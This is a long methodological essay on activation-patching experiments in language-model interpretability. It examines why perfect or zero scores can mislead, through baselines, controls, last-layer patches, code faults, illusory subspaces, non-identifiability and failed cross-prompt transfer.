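Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, avoided this ambiguity when they studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used 1,000 random pairs of two-digit numbers, each in both orders, and patched in activations from prompts with different numbers. When they copied activations from a run on 60 and 10 into a run on 3 and 10, the model answered 3, so the patch had carried the position of the larger number rather than its value. They also found that one attention head copies the first number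 to the position of the second, where MLP neurons compare the two. If Llama works similarly, heads that only deliver the numbers could repair an answer without comparing them.

The same design would work for Sandoval's patch. Suppose the recipient is the chat prompt about 9.8 and 9.11, and the donors are plain prompts about 7.2 and 3.5, in either order. The explanations then predict different answers:

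| What the copied heads carry | Donor: 7.2 or 3.5 | Donor: 3.5 or 7.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers, or which position holds the larger one | 9.8 | 9.11 |
| The donor's answer | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Only the prompt format | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Nothing relevant | 9.11 | 9.11 |

If the first row turns out to be right, the researcher could repeat the patch while holding the outputs of later MLPs at their unpatched values, as Hindupur and colleagues did. If freezing the next few MLPs undoes the repair, the heads are probably moving the numbers rather than comparing them.

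The chat format may not disturb the comparison at all. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models to compare a number in scientific notation with one in ordinary notation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly 55% of the time, but a simple classifier could read the right answer from its activations 95% of the time. Applying such a classifier to decimals in the chat format would show whether the activations contain the right comparison even when the model's answer is wrong.

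Yuchi and colleagues also found that two other models almost always chose the second number, whatever its value. Sandoval's templates all put 9.11 second, so on these prompts a preference for the second number gives the same answer as a mistake about decimals. Putting 9.11 first would distinguish the two.

### Does the repair need exactly eight heads?

There are 12,870 ways to choose eight of the 16 even heads. The instructions for reproducing the study are to test every combination of every size, for even and odd heads separately, with 50 trials each. That comes to 131,070 combinations and about 6.6 million trials. Sandoval reports more than 3,000 trials in total and four to five hours of computing time. Running 6.6 million trials in five hours would require more than 360 per second, one prompt at a time, so Sandoval probably didn't test most of the combinations.

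The sampling unit here is the combination of heads. At 50 trials each, 3,000 trials cover 60 combinations. If those 60 were chosen at random from the 12,870 possible combinations of eight even heads, and all of them worked, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit for the share that fail would be 6.0%, or about 770 combinations. Under greedy decoding, one trial per combination would have been enough, so the same 3,000 trials could have covered 3,000 combinations.

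Even a complete test on this prompt would not show that eight is a meaningful number. A threshold can appear if each head moves the output a little closer to the correct answer, and it could then be five heads for one number pair and eleven for another. One could test this by finding the threshold separately for many pairs and recording the logits as well as the answers.

The zeros for the odd heads also come from one prompt. The zeros in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, support a broader conclusion. In one experiment on a Llama model, disabling each of 12 attention heads corrected none of 192 held-out errors. If the errors are independent, the upper limit on each head's correction rate is 1.9%.

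Sandoval also suggests that using only eight even heads for numerical tasks would cut attention computation by 75%. In the patching experiment, the other 24 heads of layer 10 kept running, and the copied activations came from a donor run in which every head was active. Testing the suggestion would require switching off those 24 heads in both runs and checking the model's answers on many numerical problems.

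## What else can produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%?

Sandoval's patch corrected either every trial or none, depending on how many heads it copied. The scoring rule alone can cause such a jump between 0% and 100%, even if every head contributes equally. Errors in the code and the choice of test items can also produce either score, whatever the model's mechanism is.

### Items the model gets wrong

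Many repair experiments include only items on which the unpatched model fails, so its accuracy on those items is 0% before the experiment starts. Ding and Zhang (2026) ran such an experiment in *Causal Tongue-Tie*. They asked language models yes-or-no questions about cause and effect in which the evidence in the prompt contradicts common sense, for instance by stating that smoking prevents lung cancer. Most of the models gave the evidence-supported answer only about half the time, although a simple classifier could read that answer from their activations about 97% of the time.

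For the patching experiment, Ding and Zhang took the 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had answered wrongly. The donors came from 41 questions in which the evidence agrees with common sense and which the model had answered correctly. In 40 of the 42 pairs, donor and recipient had the same causal structure, meaning the same pattern of which variable influences which. The patch replaced the activation at the last token in layer 27. Ding and Zhang ran the same 42 questions under five conditions:

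| Condition | What the patch writes | Correct answers | Reported 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | Nothing | 0 of 42 (0%) | 0% to 0% |
| Self-patch | The question's own activation | 0 of 42 (0%) | 0% to 0% |
| Mean direction | Its own activation plus the average donor–recipient difference | 8 of 42 (19.0%) | 9.5% to 31.0% |
| Random donor | The activation from an unrelated question | 13 of 42 (31.0%) | 16.7% to 45.2% |
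| Matched donor | The activation from the paired question | 24 of 42 (57.1%) | 42.9% to 71.4% |

The intervals come from a bootstrap, which always gives an interval of zero width when all results are the same. For the unpatched run, the interval of 0% to 0% happens to be right, because the questions were chosen because the model got them wrong. A Clopper-Pearson interval of 0% to 8.4% would imply uncertainty where there is none. Ding and Zhang mark the score "0 by definition" in their chart, and it isn't an estimate of anything about the model. Estimating how often the model answers such questions correctly would require all 80 of them, including those it got right.

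Selection has a different effect when a model samples its answers at random. If the model answers a question correctly half the time, that question has a 50% chance of entering the set of failures. If it does, the model still has a 50% chance of answering it correctly on the next run without any patch. Researchers can measure this effect by rerunning the selected questions unpatched.

### Self-patches and random donors

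A self-patch overwrites an activation with an identical copy, so the output should stay the same. If it changes, the patching code is disturbing the run. *RouteVerify* (2026) and *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) include the same check. However, the output also stays the same if the code writes nothing, so the self-patch score of 0 of 42 can't show that the code works. The other patches in this experiment changed some answers, which shows that the code wrote something.

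Comparing the matched donor's 57% with the baseline of 0% would exaggerate the effect of matching. The model starts with a wrong answer to every question and only two answers are possible, so any change of answer counts as a correction. A patch that replaced each answer with a coin toss would correct about 21 of the 42 answers. The correction rate for an uninformative patch also depends on the mix of right answers. For example, a patch that made the model always say "Yes" would correct exactly the questions whose right answer is "Yes".

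The random donor measures this background rate by overwriting the same activation with another realistic one that isn't matched to the question. The useful comparison is therefore 57% against 31%, or 24 corrections against 13. Ding and Zhang make this comparison and attribute the 31% to a mild tendency to answer "Yes" when the activation is scrambled.

Random donors can do well in other experiments too. *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* (2026) compares donors for a patch that restores a Qwen model's answers to 31 puzzles. An activation from a clean run on the same puzzle recovered 61% of the answers, a random one 39%, and a vector of zeros 16%. A single activation used for all 31 puzzles recovered 55%, so most of the repair didn't require information about the particular puzzle.

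Researchers design controls to keep some properties of the real patch and remove others. *Readable, Faithful, Used* shuffles the 128 numbers in a donor activation, which preserves their values and the vector's length but not their order. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two controls, a donor prompt with the same rule but different tokens and a patch to randomly chosen heads. It credits the proposed circuit with a repair only if the matched patch beats both controls.

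A near-perfect score is more informative if the controls could have matched it but didn't. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) compares patches from the same item with 50 random reassignments of donors to items in each of five models. Patches from the same item recovered about 100% of the effect or more, while the controls had negative recovery on average. In every model, the same-item patches also recovered more than the best of the 50 controls.

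### Patches at the last layer

Layer 27 is the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so after it the model only normalises the final token's vector and converts it into logits. If the patch overwrites the layer's output, as Ding and Zhang describe, the patched run produces exactly the donor's logits and therefore the donor's answer. That answer was correct for the donor's question, so the patch "corrects" the recipient whenever the two questions have the same right answer.

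The 57% would then be the share of pairs with the same right answer. The lead over random donors might only be due to different mixes of "Yes" and "No" answers in the two groups of donors. This makes the experiment weak evidence about how the model handles causal information, even with the right control. Patching an earlier layer would be more informative, because the later layers would still have to combine the donor's activation with the recipient's prompt.

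For the same reason, a patch at the last layer can score 100% in any model. *Refit the Probe* (2026) patched Mamba-130M, a small language model, and measured how much of the gap between failing and working runs the patch closed. At the last layer, the patch closed 100% of the gap in all four training runs, which the paper treats as a check of the code. One layer earlier, it closed 97.5% on one task and 98.4% on another. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) omits the last layer from its patching results because a patch there comes close to reading out the donor's logits.

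### Faulty and destructive patches

Researchers usually patch a model with a hook, a small function that the software calls whenever the model reaches a certain layer. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) describes how hooks can fail without warning. The study copies activations from runs in which a question ends with a correct answer into runs in which it ends with a wrong one. In earlier versions of the code, the patching hook and the library's own hooks for recording activations called each other in a loop. Sometimes the program crashed, and sometimes it kept running and returned NaN ("not a number") instead of valid outputs.

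Marín measured effects on a continuous scale, where NaN is easy to notice, but a yes-or-no score can hide it. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN returns false. If a trial succeeds only when the logit of the predicted answer exceeds that of the original answer, every trial with NaN logits scores 0. After 50 such trials, a researcher would report 0 of 50 with a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0% to 7.1%, although she never tested the patch. If she instead counted any change from the original answer as a success, the same fault could give her 50 of 50.

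Copying activations to the wrong position can also produce a score of 0%. Programs often make prompts equally long by adding filler tokens, which don't affect the model's answer. If the code overwrites the activations at one of these tokens by mistake, the answer stays the same in every trial.

A second fault in Marín's study seemed to produce full recovery in one model, StableLM-2. The code took the donor activations from the wrong place, so each patch carried information from near the end of the donor run. Average recovery was about 100% or more throughout the model, even in the earliest layers. Marín considered this impossible for a valid patch and excluded the model from the conclusions.

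Full recovery at every layer may not indicate an error here. Marín describes runs that differ only in their final token. If a patch replaces the whole residual-stream vector at that token, everything the model computes afterwards is the same as in the donor run, so recovery should be 100% at every layer. The average recovery near zero in LLaMA-2 13B would then be the suspicious result. But some example answers in the appendix are whole sentences, and this reasoning doesn't apply to them if the patch covers only the last token.

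A patch can also reach the model as intended but make its output incoherent. Incoherent text scores 0% in an experiment that measures how often a particular answer appears and 100% in one that measures how often damage breaks the right answer. Thavarasa and Sukumar tested this by replacing the real activation with a random vector of the same length. With their minimum probability for *dog* and *cat*, only about 2% of these patches counted as flips. A zero is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher has shown that the patch reached the model and left its output coherent.

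### Seven heads or eight

Accuracy records only which of two answers has the higher logit. Suppose that the right answer trails the wrong one by 3 logits in the recipient run, and that 16 attention heads each add 0.4 to the gap when the researcher copies them from the donor run. With seven heads, the gap is −3 + 7 · 0.4 = −0.2, and the model still answers wrongly. With eight, it is +0.2, and the model answers correctly. If all 16 heads together reproduce the donor run, the results are as follows:

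| Heads copied | Gap in logits | Share of the full shift | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | −2.6 | 6% | 0% |
| 7 | −0.2 | 44% | 0% |
| 8 | +0.2 | 50% | 100% |
| 16 | +3.4 | 100% | 100% |

The jump between seven and eight heads resembles Sandoval's result for the even-numbered heads, but here the eighth head has no special role, since any eight of the 16 would work and any seven would fail.

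A researcher who tests one head at a time would find 0% accuracy for each of the 16 and might conclude that none of them matters. If she had already copied seven heads, the next one would raise accuracy from 0% to 100% and seem solely responsible for the increase. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about both errors, and a binomial interval doesn't reveal either of them.

The jump is this sharp only because every trial starts with the same gap. If the starting gaps were spread evenly between −5 and −1, seven heads would correct 45% of the prompts and eight would correct 55%. Accuracy would rise gradually from 0% with two heads to 100% with 13. A sudden change from 0% to 100% therefore suggests that the trials are very similar, as Sandoval's almost certainly were.

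Accuracy also can't fall below 0%. In an experiment that starts from wrong answers, a head that makes the wrong answer even more likely gets the same score as a head that does nothing. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a similar problem with probabilities. One attention head in GPT-2 small was known to work against the right answer. In the recipient runs, the right answer had an average probability of 0.03, so copying the head could lower it by at most 0.03, which was too little for the head to stand out from the others. The head did stand out when Zhang and Nanda used the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, which has no lower limit.

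### Partial recovery with few reversals

*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports both kinds of score for the same patch. Sadanandan and Behzadan studied models that answer questions about chest X-rays and sometimes change their answer when someone rephrases the question. One model, MedGemma-4B, has a direction in its activations that responds to formal clinical wording. They collected 158 cases in which rephrasing had reversed this model's answer, removed the change along that direction from each rephrased run, and measured the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no".

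On average, the patch recovered 44.8% of the shift in the gap, with a 95% interval of 40.1% to 49.5%. It restored the original answer in only 23 of the 158 cases, or 15%. Reporting only restored answers would make the direction look much less important than reporting only the average recovery. The baseline is again 0 of 158 because the set includes only cases whose answer had already changed.

The patch recovered more than half of the shift in 62 cases, but in at least 39 of them it didn't restore the original answer. This happens when rephrasing pushes the gap past zero and leaves it further from zero than it started. For example, if the gap goes from +1 to −3, recovering half of the shift brings it back only to −1, so the original answer isn't restored. If all 158 cases had been like this, a patch that recovered half of each shift would have scored 0 of 158.

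*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) makes the same argument for sentences in which a model must choose between two names. A patch that removes about half of one name's lead over the other has a substantial effect, even if it almost never changes which name the model chooses. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, also use logit differences to find the components that help or hinder a model when it counts the letters in a word.

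### Shifts that never change an answer

Graded measures have the opposite weakness: they can register effects that don't change the model's answer. In the example with 16 heads, copying one head moves the gap from −3.0 to −2.6, but the model still gives the same wrong answer. With enough prompts, a confidence interval for that shift would exclude zero by a wide margin.

*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) patched 48 pairs of prompts and compared the five most probable next tokens before and after. The overlap was 97% for patches in the first layers and fell to about 67% by layer 32. The paper doesn't conclude from the small early changes that the first layers are decisive. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a patch almost anywhere can leave some trace in the final result.

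A difference between two logits also doesn't account for the rest of the vocabulary. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) points out that greedy decoding depends on how a token ranks among all tokens. The right answer's logit can rise above the wrong answer's while a third token's logit remains higher than both.

Damage can also look like partial recovery. If a patch made all logits equal, the gap in the example would go from −3 to 0. That is 3 of the 6.4 logits between recipient and donor, or 47% recovery, even though equal logits carry no information about the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two logits separately as well as the difference between them.

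The 44.8% recovery in *PSF-Med* is close to that figure, but general damage is unlikely to explain it. When Sadanandan and Behzadan removed the direction on 4,407 questions, the share of answers that changed after rephrasing fell from 15.6% to 10.8%, while accuracy fell only from 78.2% to 76.9%. Removing random directions of the same kind did not affect the share of changed answers.

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference for finding important components, but they compared it with probability-based measures, not with accuracy. The choice between these graded measures affected their results. When they patched GPT-2 XL on factual questions, the effect at the subject's last token was 4.3 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured in probability, but only 1.2 times when measured in logit difference. Accuracy is still the more direct measure for a claim about which answers a model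 gives.

The way researchers average graded scores can even create a 100%. Datta and colleagues weight each recovery score by its own size so that many small effects don't hide a strong one:

average = Σ(|sᵢ| · sᵢ) / Σ|sᵢ|

If a patch restores the answer fully in one case and has no effect in three others, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their ordinary average is 25%, but the weighted average is 100%.

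## Can a perfect score come from the wrong mechanism?

If a researcher has checked her patching code, chosen a sensible score and run good controls, and the patch succeeds on every trial, she can be confident that it works on prompts like those she tested. Her explanation of why it works may still be wrong, because a different mechanism could produce the same score.

### Two mechanisms with the same prediction

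The likelihood of a result under a hypothesis is the probability of getting that result if the hypothesis is true. Dividing the likelihoods of two hypotheses gives the likelihood ratio, which determines how much the result should change a reader's mind:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The dog-and-cat subspaces might contain a general router, or they might only link the classification to the words *dog* and *cat*. Both hypotheses predict a flip on every dog-and-cat item, so the likelihood of 32 successes in 32 trials is 1³² = 1 under each, and the likelihood ratio is 1. The ratio is still 1 after 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials. A reader who initially thought the general router three times as probable as the word-specific link should still think so after seeing these results.

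Meanwhile, the Clopper-Pearson interval has narrowed from 89.1–100% to 99.6–100%, but this doesn't help choose between the two hypotheses because both predict a 100% success rate. More trials help only against hypotheses that predict a lower rate. If a rival mechanism would succeed on 95% of prompts, a perfect score over n trials favours the 100% hypothesis by a factor of 1/0.95ⁿ, which is 13 to 1 after 50 trials and 169 to 1 after 100.

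A score of 0% can also have more than one explanation. If damaging a component never changes the answer, the model may not use that component, or a second component may take over when the first one fails. Under either explanation, the expected score is 0% regardless of the sample size.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) places this problem among four ways an explanation of a network can go wrong. The first is estimation error. The title refers to an example from 2009, in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis that did not correct for the number of comparisons found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The second is misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. The third is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally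 well. The fourth is a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim. A binomial interval covers part of the first problem, and a perfect score is evidence against the second, but neither addresses the third or fourth.

### A patch through an unused pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows how a patch can produce the right output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. The risk arises when researchers overwrite only part of an activation. In the simplest case they choose one direction v, a vector of length 1, and replace only the activation's component along it:

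patched = recipient + (d − r) · v

Here d and r are the components of the donor's and the recipient's activations along v.

The paper's smallest example is a network that returns the number it receives. For an input x, it computes three hidden values, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and then the output 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. The input reaches the output through h₃. The value h₁ also contains the input but is disconnected, because its output weight is 0. The value h₂ is dormant, meaning it is always 0 but would affect the output if changed.

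Suppose that a researcher patches along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, which is v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The recipient input is 1 and the donor input is 5:

1. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) in the recipient run and (5, 0, 5) in the donor run.
2. Their components along v are 1/√2 and 5/√2. The whole difference, 4/√2, comes from the disconnected value h₁.
3. The patch adds (4/√2) · v = (2, 2, 0) to the recipient's hidden values, which become (3, 2, 1).
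4. The output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

The network returns the donor's number even though h₃, the value it normally uses, still contains the recipient's 1. The change in output came from h₂, which is 0 in every normal run. The arithmetic works for any two numbers, so the patch would succeed in a million trials out of a million. A patch that copies h₃ would also succeed every time.

Large models have plenty of room for such directions. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 internal values and converts them into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the internal space have no effect on the output. The paper looked for examples in a task called indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 small reads a sentence that mentions Mary and John and breaks off where John hands something to the other person, and correctly continues it with "Mary". It used distributed alignment search,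 which trains a direction until patching it has the desired effect. Patching the direction it found in one MLP layer removed 46.7% of the right name's lead over the other name on average. Patching that direction without its disconnected part removed only 13.5%, and patching the entire layer increased the lead by 8%.

By contrast, a direction in the residual stream removed 140.7% of the lead, so the wrong name was usually ahead afterwards. Leaving out the part that the relevant later attention heads don't read lowered the figure to 127.5%. The comparison suggests that the model uses the residual-stream direction for this task but not the MLP direction.

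The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of the answers, far from a perfect score. The paper's patches for facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, did change the answers, and their effect also disappeared without the disconnected part.

### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these directions illusions. Some of them developed distributed alignment search. For their main argument, they apply Makelov et al.'s test, which removes the disconnected part of a direction, to h₃ in the small network. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the second part alone changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the pathway that everyone agrees is real.

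The figure of 1.8 depends on using the second part at its reduced length. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the second part to that length returns the output to 5. But removing the disconnected part of the direction through the dormant value and rescaling the rest also gives 5. This is because the network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden space, so overwriting the component along that direction always produces the donor's output. The test can't distinguish the two patches, so the calculation supports a weaker conclusion than the one Wu and colleagues draw, but it still counts against the test.

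They also say the small network can be seen as computing x − x + x, with the input copied in two different ways. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* similarly accepts that rotating the hidden space turns the supposedly illusory direction into the faithful one, and that the labels are artificial in this example. For GPT-2, it relies on other evidence. Replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers gave an even stronger direction, so the direction's existence doesn't depend on anything the layer learned. The paper also expects such directions in almost every MLP layer between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all those layers took part in the task.

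Wu and colleagues find the experiments on real models unconvincing too. GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the name sentences right, so they read a flip rate of about 4% as a failure to find any structure. In the experiment on facts, the researchers trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction fits a trivial algorithm, "return the donor's answer", and many directions might fit it perfectly. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

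The two groups largely agree about what the patched models do but disagree about how to describe it. When interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, Wu and colleagues consider the written algorithm a faithful explanation of the network "under the set of interventions we perform". Both patches on the small network meet that standard. Their scores could differ only under a larger set of interventions. For example, if the researcher first held h₂ at 0, the patch through the dormant value would fail every time and the patch on h₃ would still work.

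### Perfect scores on untrained models

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when researchers train something more complicated than a direction. They use an alignment map, an invertible function that converts an activation into new coordinates. The researcher replaces some of these coordinates with the donor's and converts the result back. The usual linear map can only rotate or reflect the space, while a non-linear map can also bend it.

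Sutter and colleagues prove that without any restriction on the map, a perfect alignment exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task. The proof's most important conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that each layer has activations leading to every possible output. Roughly, the first condition lets the map treat every input as a separate case, and the second ensures that it can always return an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. The proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could find such a map from a limited number of examples, so they tried to find one.

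The experiments compared three kinds of map: the identity (which leaves the coordinates unchanged), linear maps, and non-linear maps in the form of an invertible neural network. One task was to decide, given two pairs of vectors, whether the vectors match in both pairs or differ in both. The most complex non-linear map reached an interchange intervention accuracy above 80% on a small network with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task.

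The other task used the sentences about two names. The algorithm determines whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and then picks the right name. Sutter and colleagues aligned it with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters, and the non-linear map reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. After full training, the two smallest models still couldn't do the task. The largest began to learn it after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect before and throughout training.

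Sutter and colleagues measured these accuracies on test sentences they had not used to train the map, so an interval would be a valid estimate of how often the patch works on similar sentences. But accuracy was low when the test sentences contained only names that were absent from the training sentences. The map had apparently learned something about particular names. The model was untrained, so it can't have contributed an algorithm for the task.

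If the same analysis gives 100% on both a trained and an untrained model, the score is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends making this comparison routinely, as a test against the hypothesis that the network computes nothing relevant. For a more specific comparison, researchers can randomise only one block of the network or use a partly trained model.

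The results support restricting the maps. Linear maps came close to 100% only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and during training their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance on the task. A high score from a linear map was therefore more informative about the model, which Sutter and colleagues find intuitive but say they can't justify formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also have partly learned the task. They can also miss information that the model encodes non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the encoding is linear, and otherwise examining how accuracy changes with the map's complexity.

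Plain activation patching copies a whole activation and has no map to train, so it avoids this particular problem. Restricting the map to be linear reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Thavarasa and Sukumar's subspaces were linear but still fitted only one pair of words.

### Several explanations without a single error

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing explanations in networks small enough that they could list every candidate. They trained the networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR has 16 ordered pairs of donor and recipient, so a score of 100% on all of them has no sampling error.

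A network can compute XOR in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Or it could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second", and answer yes if either holds. These two algorithms have different intermediate results but give the same answer for every input.

Méloux and colleagues analysed a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They wrote down two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate results under interchange interventions. Each algorithm reached an accuracy of exactly 1 at several locations in the network. They then started from the network instead and listed the circuits, or sub-networks, that compute XOR on their own. Many circuits made no errors, and a single circuit often allowed several consistent interpretations of which neuron acts as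 which logic gate.

Some of these explanations could be true together, although two different readings of the same neurons are harder to reconcile. A network may contain several pathways, each sufficient to produce the answer, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls overdetermination. An explanation based on one pathway's perfect score would then be correct but incomplete. More targeted interventions can help find the others, such as disabling one pathway and testing whether another produces the answer without it.

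Whether the wrong mechanism matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably. A researcher who claims to have found *the* algorithm needs stricter criteria than accuracy, or several kinds of evidence that agree.

### Circuits that change with the data

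Researchers can't list every possible circuit in a language model, so they usually estimate how much each connection matters, average the estimates over a dataset and keep the strongest connections. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much the resulting circuit depends on the data and settings. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three language tasks, and repeated the search on 100 bootstrap resamples of each dataset.

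The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections that both contain divided by the number that at least one contains, so it ranges from 0 for circuits with nothing in common to 1 for identical circuits. The average overlap was 0.561 between circuits from bootstrap resamples, 0.790 for new datasets of the same kind, and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. The lower bootstrap overlap is surprising, because a new dataset also brings sampling variation. Part of the reason may be that a bootstrap resample contains on average only about 63% of the original examples, many of them more than once.

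The search settings mattered even more. On a task about comparing years, one configuration found 28 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama model and another found 10, and they shared only three, an overlap of 0.086. Yet the two circuits reproduced the model's answers almost equally well, with error rates of 19% and 20%. On the task about names, two circuits shared only one connection, an overlap of 0.071, but both gave a different answer from the model on about 69% of inputs, so neither explains much of its behavior.

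Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability. An unstable result might stabilize with more data or better estimates, but non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data, as in the XOR network, where there is no more data to collect. Researchers can detect instability by resampling, and Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an average bootstrap overlap of at least 0.8 before calling a circuit stable. A circuit could pass that test and still have equally good alternatives that the search method never selects.

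### Repair without transfer

A mechanism claim often rests on several results at once. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether a combination of three common ones is enough to show that an attention head carries a computation. The study separates four questions:

1. **Necessity:** does removing the head damage the behaviour?
2. **Decodability:** can a simple classifier read information about the task from the head's activation?
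3. **Same-prompt repair:** after the head has been removed, does restoring its original activation in the same prompt undo the damage?
4. **Cross-prompt transfer:** does copying the activation into a prompt that asks for a different computation make the model perform the donor's computation?

Quirke studied three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. The clearest case is clock times in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, cutting its probability to about 15% of its former value. The largest drop on any other kind of prompt was 0.486. A classifier using the activations of heads selected this way identified the kind of task in a Qwen prompt with 77% to 91% accuracy. Restoring the leading head's activation in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, compared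 with 6% when Quirke restored it only in the answer.

These results would fit a head that signals whether to add or subtract. Quirke tested this by copying the head's activation from a prompt about adding hours (the donor) into one about subtracting them (the recipient). The log-probability of the donor's answer rose by 1.209, which looks like a successful transfer. But it rose by 1.338 in a control where both prompts required the same computation in different forms. If the head signaled the operation, the first patch should have had the larger effect. Implausible answers also became more probable, so the head's activation seems to carry information about the donor prompt in general.

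The same pattern appeared in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On prompts about digits, restoring one head repaired all the damage (a recovery of 1.00), but transferring its activation changed the donor answer's log-probability by only 0.001. All eight heads or groups of heads that strongly repaired the damage within the prompt failed the transfer test. The full test covered only attention heads, in about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, so other components could still perform the computation.

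Researchers who stopped after the third question could have reported a perfect repair and described the head as where the model selects the operation. Repair puts back everything the head normally contributes, including general context, so it can't show which part of that contribution matters. The random donors in the earlier experiments raise a similar question about the answer, but testing a claim about computations requires a control that keeps the computation fixed.

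### When a zero counts as evidence

A failed transfer is informative only if the experiment could have detected a successful one. Quirke therefore requires an experiment to pass validity gates, set in advance, before treating a zero as a "bounded negative", a result that limits how large the effect can be. If the experiment fails them, the zero doesn't count as evidence in either direction.

Quirke applied this rule to prompts of the form (a ± b) × c. In Qwen, the activations clearly showed whether the inner operation was addition or subtraction. Quirke calculated the average difference between the two, added it to the activations at one layer while the model wrote its answer, and counted how often the model gave the answer for the other operation. The gates required that:

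- the model answered enough of the prompts correctly without any intervention;
- changing the prompt itself produced the expected change in the answer;
- at least one strength of the intervention left answers intact when the operation stayed the same;
- the intervention at that strength had a measurable effect on the output.

All four passed, and the model gave the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials in each direction. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 10.9%, well below the 30% effect that Quirke had chosen beforehand to rule out. The result was the same for (a ± b) + c. An attempt on Llama failed its checks before the intervention began, and Quirke draws no conclusion from it.

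An experiment can pass a gate narrowly. On the multiplication prompts, the intervention strongly affected the output in only one of the two directions, so the two scores of 0 out of 32 are not equally good evidence, even though their confidence intervals are identical.

A positive control tests more than a gate does, because it applies the method to a case where the effect is known to exist. Quirke's first positive control used a function vector, an average activation that represents a task. Adding it to prompts that didn't specify the task raised Qwen's success rate from 26.7% to 80.0%. But the rate stayed at 0% when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, which is the harder condition used in the transfer experiments.

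For a second control, Quirke trained a tiny model to add and subtract, three times from different random starting values. All three versions learned the task perfectly, but only one stored the choice of operation in a compact form. In that version, the intervention raised the rate of switched answers from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best random vector of the same size. The method can therefore override an instruction in at least one tiny model. Neither control involved attention heads in a large model, so Quirke doesn't conclude that the effect is absent there.

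### Where rival explanations disagree

Accuracies of exactly 0% or 100% are still useful for testing mechanisms. A universal claim, such as "this patch switches the operation in any prompt", implies that the probability of failure is zero. A single failure therefore refutes it, once the researcher has ruled out other causes, such as a faulty patch or a prompt that the model can't answer even without the patch. A claim that the patch nearly always works is harder to refute because it allows for occasional failures.

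Successes are evidence for a mechanism when a rival explanation predicts failure. Suppose a general router would succeed with any pair of answer words, while a link specific to *dog* and *cat* would give the predicted answer for a new pair only 5% of the time, by luck. Three successes with three new pairs would favour the general router by 1/0.05³, or 8,000 to 1. In the actual experiment, one new pair, *fox* and *owl*, was enough to reject the general router.

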